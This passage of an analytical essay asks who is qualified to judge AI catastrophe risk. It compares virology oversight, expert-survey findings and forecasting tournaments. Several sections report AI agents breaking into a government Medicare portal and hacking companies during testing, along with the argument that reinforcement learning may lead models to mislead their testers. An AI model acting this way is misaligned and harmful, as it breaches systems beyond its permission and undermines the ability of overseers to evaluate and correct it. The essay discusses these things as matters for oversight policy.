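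Rasmussen made this argument in an October 2026 satire that retold the year's AI incidents as leaks from virology laboratories. A virus from Lab 1, evidently OpenAI, infects hosts at a competitor, and later viruses reach Europe and the Australian government. Lab 2, evidently Anthropic, also leaks viruses and boasts that it has engineered some too dangerous for most other laboratories to know about. An imagined member of the public grows more alarmed after each leak and eventually suggests that "maybe there should be some external oversight". The satire relies on readers agreeing that nobody would let virologists behave this way.

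The incidents behind the satire resemble laboratory accidents. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the incidents happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. Rules about which products a company may sell would not have prevented them, just as rules about vaccines do not stop a virus from escaping a laboratory.

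The companies' conduct afterwards supports the argument about trust. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has since apologised for its delay. It also published a report on the Hugging Face attack and let outside investigators examine it, which is more than the law clearly required.

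Rasmussen describes her own profession too favourably. She says that institutions, local and federal authorities and sometimes international bodies all regulate virology, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. Yet federal policy leaves the first judgement about a risky experiment to the scientist who wants to do it. The journalist Alison Young, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has spent more than 15 years uncovering leaks and accidents at prestigious American laboratories. Her work strengthens the case for outside scrutiny, because an outsider found failures that the laboratories had not publicised.

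One objection to outside judges is that they may not know enough. David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, and James Le Duc, who directed the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, raised it about virology. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway*, they want the leaders of research organisations, not government agents, to be responsible for laboratory safety. People who run a laboratory know its equipment and staff best. But Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked at the institute that Franz had commanded, and colleagues who saw him daily did not prevent the attacks.

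Virologists have also objected that AI companies are outsiders who know too little about the field to judge its risks. In *Regulate or die!*, the pandemic historian Honigsbaum (2026) compares warnings about AI with earlier fears about gain-of-function research and discusses the five Claude cases that Anthropic disclosed. The virologist Kristian Andersen said that many of them were "just basic research" with frightening names. Andersen's deeper complaint was that a company like Anthropic can decide that a kind of research is dangerous and simply shut it down.

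Honigsbaum says he cannot judge whether prophecies of AI doom are overblown, but he can still point out that designing a virus on paper is very different from producing a weapon, which requires an advanced laboratory and people willing to run dangerous experiments. He also quotes Rasmussen's claim that AI companies promote fear of imaginary bioweapons to escape regulation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the open letter that prompted it, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to regulate the industry.

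Ignorant outsiders can do damage, as American agencies did when they halted tuberculosis projects in the name of preventing pandemics. That is a reason to choose outside judges carefully and give them access, but it doesn't make the company a neutral judge of itself. The companies' own knowledge was also incomplete. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's incident, other developers found similar ones that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may never see an incident.

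Even someone who thinks AI poses no threat to civilisation can accept this modest conclusion, as Huang does when he calls for outside auditors. It does not establish who the outsiders should be, and a virologist's experience of containment does not qualify her to inspect a data centre.

### Manheim's case against the comparison

David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both biological risk and AI, argued in 2024 that the two differ too much for the comparison to help much, though he thought similar safeguards might sometimes work in both fields. The differences he describes are relevant here only where they affect who can judge the risk.

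The most important difference Manheim identifies is that a pathogen attacks bodies, whereas AI could also do harm through computers, power grids, banks, courts or elections. Bodies change slowly and medicine has studied them for centuries, but few of these other systems have defences that anyone fully understands. We can therefore be fairly confident of naming nearly all the specialists needed to assess a pandemic, but nobody can do the same for AI. The difference also weakens AI builders' claim to authority, because training a model doesn't teach an engineer how a power grid fails.

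Manheim also contrasted the resources behind each field. The world spends trillions of dollars a year on health. Most of this pays for ordinary care, but governments can redirect much of it in a pandemic. He estimated that work on AI risk involves a few thousand people and at most tens of millions of dollars. The difference matters because decades of practice have taught health specialists which measures work. AI safety specialists have had much less chance to learn what works in their own field, so even the best of them deserve less deference on remedies than a good epidemiologist does.

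Doctors and laboratories also know which diseases to report and to whom. Manheim noted in 2024 that AI had no such rules and no body to receive reports. Some places now have both, but the rules are narrow. According to Fischer and Presta, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But no breakout has clearly met the definition in these laws. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate, although it is unclear whether EU law required a report. Until governments define incidents more broadly and share the reports, nobody outside the companies can get the kind of experience that epidemiologists get from disease surveillance.

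Manheim thought virologists mostly follow safety rules because the rules protect them too. A careless virologist may catch the disease, whereas the engineers whose agent broke into the Medicare portal were in no physical danger. This difference in motives, rather than knowledge, strengthens the case against letting AI companies judge themselves, because their engineers have less personal reason to be cautious than virologists do.

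He also observed that a treaty bans biological weapons, while no international law bans dangerous AI. He described breaches of the treaty in recent decades as few, small and unsuccessful, which leaves out the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. In any case, a treaty governs what states may do, so it doesn't help identify who can estimate a risk.

Matias and Zhang add a difference that may matter as much as any of Manheim's. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Matias and Zhang argue that this gives models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that scientists have no reliable method to prevent it. A virus does not spread differently because researchers are observing it, so epidemiologists have no training in this problem. People who understand how developers train and test models are best placed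 to work on it. On this point, the comparison with pandemics makes technical knowledge of AI look less important than it is.

### When the AI risk is a pandemic

Manheim set aside the cases in which AI itself contributes to a biological disaster. They support a simpler argument that needs no analogy:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
2. Judging how likely this is requires knowledge of pathogens, laboratories and epidemics.
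3. Therefore biosecurity specialists are needed to judge this part of AI risk.

Few people on any side dispute this. Cantrill himself wanted people to ask those who know how to make viruses. But the specialists disagree, as several showed within a month in the autumn of 2026.

Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) reprints an article that the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote after talking to Claire Dillavou, an epidemiologist who has worked in technology. Jetelina says that AI makes knowledge easier to get, for example by summarising research and helping to plan experiments. But people must still grow and handle pathogens, and she expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. Like Wilke, she thinks viruses face a trade-off between killing and spreading, but there are exceptions such as smallpox, which spread readily and killed around three in ten of those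 infected. Jetelina leaves open how much of the difficulty of making a pathogen lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill.

Kaelber gives AI more credit. He writes that it already outperforms experts at some design tasks, and that it lets moderately skilled people change which species a known virus infects or help it evade drugs. But he thinks AI cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one. His evidence includes the design of proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022 about one design in 1,000 worked, and by 2025 about half did. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a team that tests ten has this chance of at least one success:

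2022: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

2025: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

A small team can now do work that once needed a large one. Changing how a virus behaves in a living animal is harder than making one protein stick to another, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of the present danger. Kaelber criticises Wilke and David Bellamy, another specialist in both AI and virus design, for encouraging complacency. But he too rejects the fear that AI will invent a virus that could end civilisation.

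Raj Panjabi, a physician and former senior White House biosecurity official, focuses more on when to act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in Cambodia and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because his team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a pandemic, and local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

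He wants similar triggers for AI, each with a response that officials have agreed in advance. One trigger would be evidence that a person without advanced training had used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert. Others would be an order for a dangerous AI-designed genetic sequence, and proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. None of these has a definition as settled as sustained human transmission. Virologists and AI specialists would have to decide together how much help counts as solving the problem.

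All three think that the physical work of making a pathogen remains a serious obstacle. They disagree mainly about where to intervene. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test AI models before companies deploy them. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on the leading general-purpose models, or slower development, would do much against biological threats, because chatbots are not the most important tools for designing viruses. He would put most effort into defeating pandemics caused by known viruses. If Kaelber is right, evaluators who test only chatbots will miss the most important tools. Panjabi partly allows for this by asking for ways to trace what specialised biological design systems produce.

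Some other specialists were more alarmed, and some less. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, as saying that it takes only "a very small tweak" to turn work on gene therapy into something much more harmful. Jha has founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a stake in the subject, though he may have founded it because he was worried. After reading about Anthropic's five cases, the physician Céline Gounder wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026) that she was "very, very worried". Honigsbaum quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who thought the effect of chatbots on the overall risk was "modest" for now.

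An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help, compared with what they could do without it. For a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, this is:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

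Suppose 5% of beginners complete the task unaided and 12% complete it with AI. The uplift is then 7 percentage points. Running the test properly requires both virologists, who have to choose a task that resembles the dangerous one closely enough, and AI specialists, who have to make sure that the beginners use the model well. Even a well-run test would not measure how many people want to cause a pandemic or how far the pathogen would spread.

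*Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares AI with a tutor who helps someone repair a washing machine and, unlike a manual, responds to each problem as it comes up. If AI can tutor people at the laboratory bench like this, it may weaken the obstacle that Jetelina and Panjabi rely on. Tabarrok, an economist, offers no measurement of how well such tutoring works, but his main recommendation does not depend on one. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens and developing vaccines in advance would also help against natural pandemics, so governments can justify them before the specialists agree about AI.

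Knowledge of pandemics does not make biosecurity specialists especially qualified to judge the other ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Jetelina mentioned an AI researcher who put the chance that humanity would be wiped out by 2030 at over 10%. She wrote that she did not know whether the estimate was accurate, and then discussed the biology.

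## How specialists in different disciplines rate the same technology

Jetelina set aside the AI researcher's forecast and kept to the biology. Other specialists have been willing to rate technologies they neither build nor study. Since the 1980s, social scientists have surveyed specialists to find out whether their discipline and employer predict how dangerous they consider a technology. In most of these surveys, people who develop a technology see less danger in it than people who study its possible harms, though there are exceptions, and AI may be one. The surveys measure what specialists believe, so they do not show which group is right.

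### Nuclear waste and genetically modified crops

In 1993 the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published *Politics and scientific expertise*, a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also thought environmental risks were higher in general, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Knowledge of what radiation does to living tissue may therefore not fully explain their views on nuclear risk. The objection to imposing risks without consent is a moral view, and a better understanding of reactors would not necessarily change it.

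Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. The split within government may reflect competing interests, because the federal government was looking for somewhere to bury the country's nuclear waste and some state would have to take it. In 1987 Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, over the state's objections. Scientists may have adopted their employers' outlook, or chosen employers who already shared theirs.

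In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues examined discipline and funding together. Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or added in the laboratory. The team interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and asked each to sort 36 statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only one statement could go at each end, so the scientists had to decide what mattered most to them. A statistical analysis then grouped scientists who had sorted the statements similarly. One group of 31 stressed that the crops' environmental effects were unpredictable, while another group of 25 thought the crops were useful and posed no unique risks.

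The two groups seldom contradicted each other and mostly focused on different issues. The cautious scientists agreed most strongly that ecosystems are so complex that the risk is unpredictable, while the favourable scientists agreed most strongly that GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional crops. Each group was nearly neutral about the other's statement. They did disagree on whether there was enough scientific knowledge to evaluate the crops' environmental safety.

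The numbers in the table come from the full breakdown of the sample. It leaves out plant breeders and a few others.

| Scientists | Stressed unpredictability | Saw no unique risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists, all with public funding | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists with only public funding | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |

Among scientists with only public funding, every ecologist stressed unpredictability, compared with half of the molecular biologists. Among molecular biologists, 15 of the 16 with industry funding saw no unique risks, compared with 7 of the 14 without it. Discipline and funding therefore each predicted scientists' views when the other stayed the same. The sample was small, and the team found participants by contacting institutions, so the exact proportions would probably differ elsewhere.

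Scientists who worked for companies were not always optimistic about GM crops. Four plant breeders at a company that did no genetic engineering all stressed unpredictability, while the two plant breeders at universities saw no unique risks. All six scientists at a foundation set up to be independent of industry and universities were in the cautious group. Kvakkestad and colleagues could not tell whether these organisations recruited people who already agreed with them or changed their employees' views after hiring them. In *Institutions and GMOs*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, Kvakkestad (2010) recommends that governments consult several disciplines and take the scientists' backgrounds into account, and argues against letting companies write the risk assessments for GM crops they want to sell.

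Later evidence has not clearly shown either group to be right. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the evolution of resistant weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. Both groups of Scandinavian scientists had mildly agreed that insects would become resistant.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices with parts billionths of a metre across. Social scientists who study the field use "upstream" for the chemists, physicists and engineers who develop the materials, and "downstream" for the toxicologists and public health researchers who study their effects.

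In 2007 Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published interviews with 20 scientists at a large American research university. Most of the upstream scientists, who develop nanotechnology, did not think it posed new or substantial risks. Most of the downstream scientists, who study its effects on health and the environment, worried that it might pose such risks and that nobody would foresee them. Much of the disagreement was about whether the materials were really new.

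Both answers are defensible. Titanium dioxide is the same compound whether its particles are large or small, so a chemist can reasonably call it familiar. But for solid spheres:

surface area per gram = 6 ÷ (density × diameter)

If a manufacturer reduces the particles' diameter from 10 microns to 10 nanometres, each gram has 1,000 times as much surface to react with lung tissue, and the particles may reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. A toxicologist can reasonably call the smaller particles new. Both scientists are right about the material, but they differ on which of its properties matter.

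*Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, based on observing and talking to scientists at work, found a similar divide. Upstream scientists played down the risk and spoke of their materials with affection. Downstream scientists emphasised uncertainty and thought some of the materials might be highly dangerous. Both groups had the same standards for safe conduct in the laboratory, so carelessness does not explain the difference. In a larger survey that also included regulators, nano-scientists and engineers perceived the least risk, while people responsible for assessing and regulating the materials perceived the most.

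People who work closely with a technology can still worry about its risks. Those who develop nanomaterials, for example, can be less worried than toxicologists but more worried than the public. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists* describes a survey comparing 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and engineers with the public. More than 30% of the scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007). For new forms of pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%. Dietram Scheufele, who led the study, stressed that the scientists were not reporting actual problems. They knew enough to see what nobody had tested, whereas most of the public had hardly thought about nanotechnology.

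### The certainty trough and the space shuttle

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a pattern that might explain why closeness to a technology has such mixed effects. He studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles and found that doubts about their accuracy were lowest among people who were committed to the missiles and used the accuracy figures but had not produced them. Doubts were higher among both the people who produced the knowledge and the people who opposed the missiles. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) rejects the simple expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it.

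The designers knew how many assumptions lay behind a missile's stated accuracy. American crews fired test missiles across the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where gravity and weather differ. Officers who planned attacks received the accuracy as a number, without the arguments behind it. Opponents of the missiles had a reason to look for weaknesses. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964 and a supporter of bombers, made the missiles' reliability an issue in his campaign. The four plant breeders who doubted GM crops may have had a similar reason, because they worked on a rival technology.

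MacKenzie drew the curve as a rough summary of several studies, rather than plotting it from a single set of measurements. It also concerns uncertainty rather than fear. A designer may doubt that a missile will hit its target without thinking missiles are likely to destroy civilisation.

The space shuttle is the best-known example of a technology whose users were more confident in it than its makers. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, discussed NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to its report. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working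 engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Unlike most disputes about catastrophic risk, this one eventually had an answer. The shuttles flew 135 times and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the chance of loss had been the same on every flight, the estimates would have implied:

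| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | about 39% |

The actual rate was 1 in 67.5, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The engineers also had better evidence. Feynman described a safety officer's review of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. The officer thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

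This is good evidence that managers can lose touch with what their own engineers know, but weaker evidence that the people who build a technology generally judge its risks well. People retell the story because the engineers were right, as they do with the outsiders who were right about COVID-19. NASA also had a long record of rocket failures to draw on, which people assessing AI catastrophe do not have.

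It is also unclear who would be in the trough for AI. Executives who rely on models that other people train are the obvious candidates, and Huang, whose chips run the models, is very sure of himself. But other executives say they are worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports privately asking almost every leader in AI which risk worries them most, and nearly all named a deadly pathogen. People can therefore run AI companies and still worry about AI, though the answers don't show how much they worry, because someone who thinks every risk is tiny can still name the largest. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely.

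### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the third survey, from 2023. Of about 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 took part. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. These answers are now three years old, so they mainly record what researchers thought before AI reached its present abilities.

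Some researchers in the survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, double the 5% for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of the difference must come from the wording or from chance differences between the two groups. Mentioning loss of control may have brought a particular scenario to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

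Several researchers objected to the survey more fundamentally. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required participants to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which Dietterich said not every researcher accepted. He also doubted that most participants were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. His criticism is fair, because two researchers who both answer 5% may be thinking of different scenarios, such as an engineered virus and a machine that seizes power, and averaging their answers conceals this.

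Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism and support work on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that she did not know what all her colleagues believed about the danger, and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. She also defended asking the question, saying it is useful to know whether most people in a field think it might end in disaster. A funder's views can influence which questions an organisation chooses to ask, but they do not make the answers false.

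Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, questioned who had answered the survey, which did not recruit from the main conferences on AI and ethics. She did not answer her invitation, because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey overrepresented junior researchers and people eager for an audience. AI Impacts had tried to reach a wider group than before, but only about 14% of those it invited took part. Half of these respondents answered 5% or more. If none of the other 86% would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 0.14 × 0.5, or 7%. If all of them would have, the share would be 93%. Neither extreme is believable, but a large sample does not remove this uncertainty.

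### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

The AI Impacts surveys did not explain why AI researchers disagree. Severin Field looked for an explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by testing how well AI experts knew AI safety vocabulary. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

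About 77% of the survey's participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78%). A person can agree with this and still consider the risks very small. 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements.

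The occupations differed most on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could simply turn off a badly behaved AI system. These are the average answers, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
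| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded Field's project. The gap between academics and industry is small by comparison, and the industry group had only about 14 members.

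The survey began by asking how familiar people were with certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another term was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

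The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Even that may be partly due to the safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks because of their work.

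The correlation also does not show who is right. Researchers who find the first arguments about AI risk unconvincing have little reason to learn the terms used in later ones. People who know the most astrological vocabulary are probably the most likely to believe in astrology, but that is not evidence for astrology. The safety researchers in Field's survey were also somewhat less familiar than other participants with difficult ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that fear of AI comes from ignorance of how it works.

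In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, three warning about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. The passages had no clear effect. But a few minutes' reading seldom changes people's minds about a subject they know well, and only 87 participants got past this stage, so the result does not rule out larger effects from years of study.

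### The MIT Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. The project, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which participants saw each other's answers and reasons. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

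For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in cyberattacks and weapons. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and adding the percentages would not give it because the categories overlap.

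The study's definition of catastrophe is also much broader than extinction. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparably severe loss of something intangible, such as democracy. A participant who expected an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore assign a high probability to catastrophe. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each life at $100,000, whereas American government agencies typically use more than $10 million when weighing the costs of safety rules. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it after a pilot test because some harms from AI already cost more than that each year.

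Experts qualified if they had at least two years of relevant work or had made three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited people directly, let participants nominate colleagues, and let members of the public nominate themselves. It could track responses for only some of these routes, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Among those who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies. The panel therefore mostly represents people who study AI's risks, and the survey provides little evidence about the views of people who build AI.

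Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so the number of judges varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own specialities, but specialists in one risk, relying too heavily on AI, do not seem to have exaggerated it. That risk came eighth when all the experts chose the three that concerned them most, but the severity rating from people who claimed expertise in it placed it twentieth. The comparison is loose because the questions were different. The published results average the ratings of everyone who rated a risk, and do not show whether computer scientists answered differently from lawyers or economists.

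An older comparison suggests that AI experts are at least as worried about AI as other groups are. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reviewed the 2023 forecasting project that also covered engineered pandemics. The project's AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Experts on other existential risks gave 2%, as did a sample of college graduates. With nuclear power, by contrast, the public had typically been much more afraid than the experts. But many of the project's specialists had attended effective altruism meetings, so its AI experts may have been more worried than most of their colleagues. The project's shorter-term forecasts can help show whether these specialists forecast well.

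### Why specialists disagree

Differences in knowledge explain some of these differences in ratings. A toxicologist knows more than a materials scientist about what particles do in the lungs, and a shuttle engineer knew more than a manager about turbine blades. Sharing information should reduce the disagreement that comes from lacking it, but the participants in the MIT study saw each other's reasons twice and still differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was.

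Training seems to affect people partly by teaching them which questions to ask. Among the Scandinavian scientists doing publicly funded basic research at universities, who had similar employers and funding, all 11 ecologists stressed unpredictability, compared with two of six molecular biologists. Ecologists study interactions among many organisms in the open over long periods, so surprises are part of their subject. Molecular biologists work with systems they can control and experiments they can repeat. Either habit could mislead someone assessing a new technology, since an ecologist may expect surprises that never come and a molecular biologist may rely too much on laboratory results to predict what will happen elsewhere.

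The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews influence scientists' judgements of risk as they do the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Scientists are always working at those limits when they estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some of the concern about new technologies among influential Americans was really a criticism of American society. By the same reasoning, someone who admires private enterprise may be too quick to believe that its products are safe.

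The clearest evidence about financial interest comes from the molecular biologists, who shared a discipline but rated the technology very differently depending on whether the GM industry paid for their work. Such a conflict of interest does not require dishonesty, because a scientist funded to develop a crop spends years on its benefits and may never have a reason to study its effects on a meadow.

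Self-selection could produce a similar pattern even if nobody's opinion changed. Suppose half of 1,000 computer science graduates think AI is dangerous and half do not. If 10% of the worried half and 30% of the unworried half take jobs building AI, 50 of the 200 builders, or 25%, will be worried. If 30% of the worried half and 10% of the unworried half take jobs in AI safety, 75% of the safety researchers will be worried. A survey would find this gap even though neither group's work had affected its opinion.

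Self-selection can also happen within a profession. Someone who becomes alarmed may resign, as Hinton and Coxon did, and a later survey of the remaining staff will show less concern than if they had stayed. To separate selection from the effects of training, money and experience, researchers would have to survey the same people before they entered a field and again years later, including those who had left. The studies of nuclear waste, nanotechnology, GM crops and AI described here did not do this.

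## How accurate specialists and forecasters have been

Surveys record how worried specialists are, but finding out who judges well requires collecting forecasts and checking them against events. Psychologists have done this for political forecasts since the 1980s and began doing it for technological catastrophes in 2022.

### Tetlock's experts and the first superforecasters

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how, in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at about the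 same rate. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer the same probability. They did no better on their own subjects than well-read people from other fields, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Some knowledge did help, since the experts outperformed undergraduates who had read only a short briefing.

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting contest. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they picked the top 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work in groups. Their team won easily and also beat the intelligence analysts. Tetlock attributed the superforecasters' success mainly to habits of mind, such as changing their opinions when the facts changed, and much less to specialist knowledge.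 But nearly all the questions concerned politics and economics and had answers within a year or two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tried similar methods on much larger and more distant dangers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, it recruited the specialists through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, a much smaller share than among the specialists.

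Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages of the forecasting tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate online groups of superforecasters and specialists, and could revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the two sides debated and forecast again. Finally, participants read the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

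The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. For questions that might not be settled until 2100, they asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it also rewards them for predicting their peers' views even if those views are wrong.

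The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
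| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from a pathogen | 1.01% | 0.012% |

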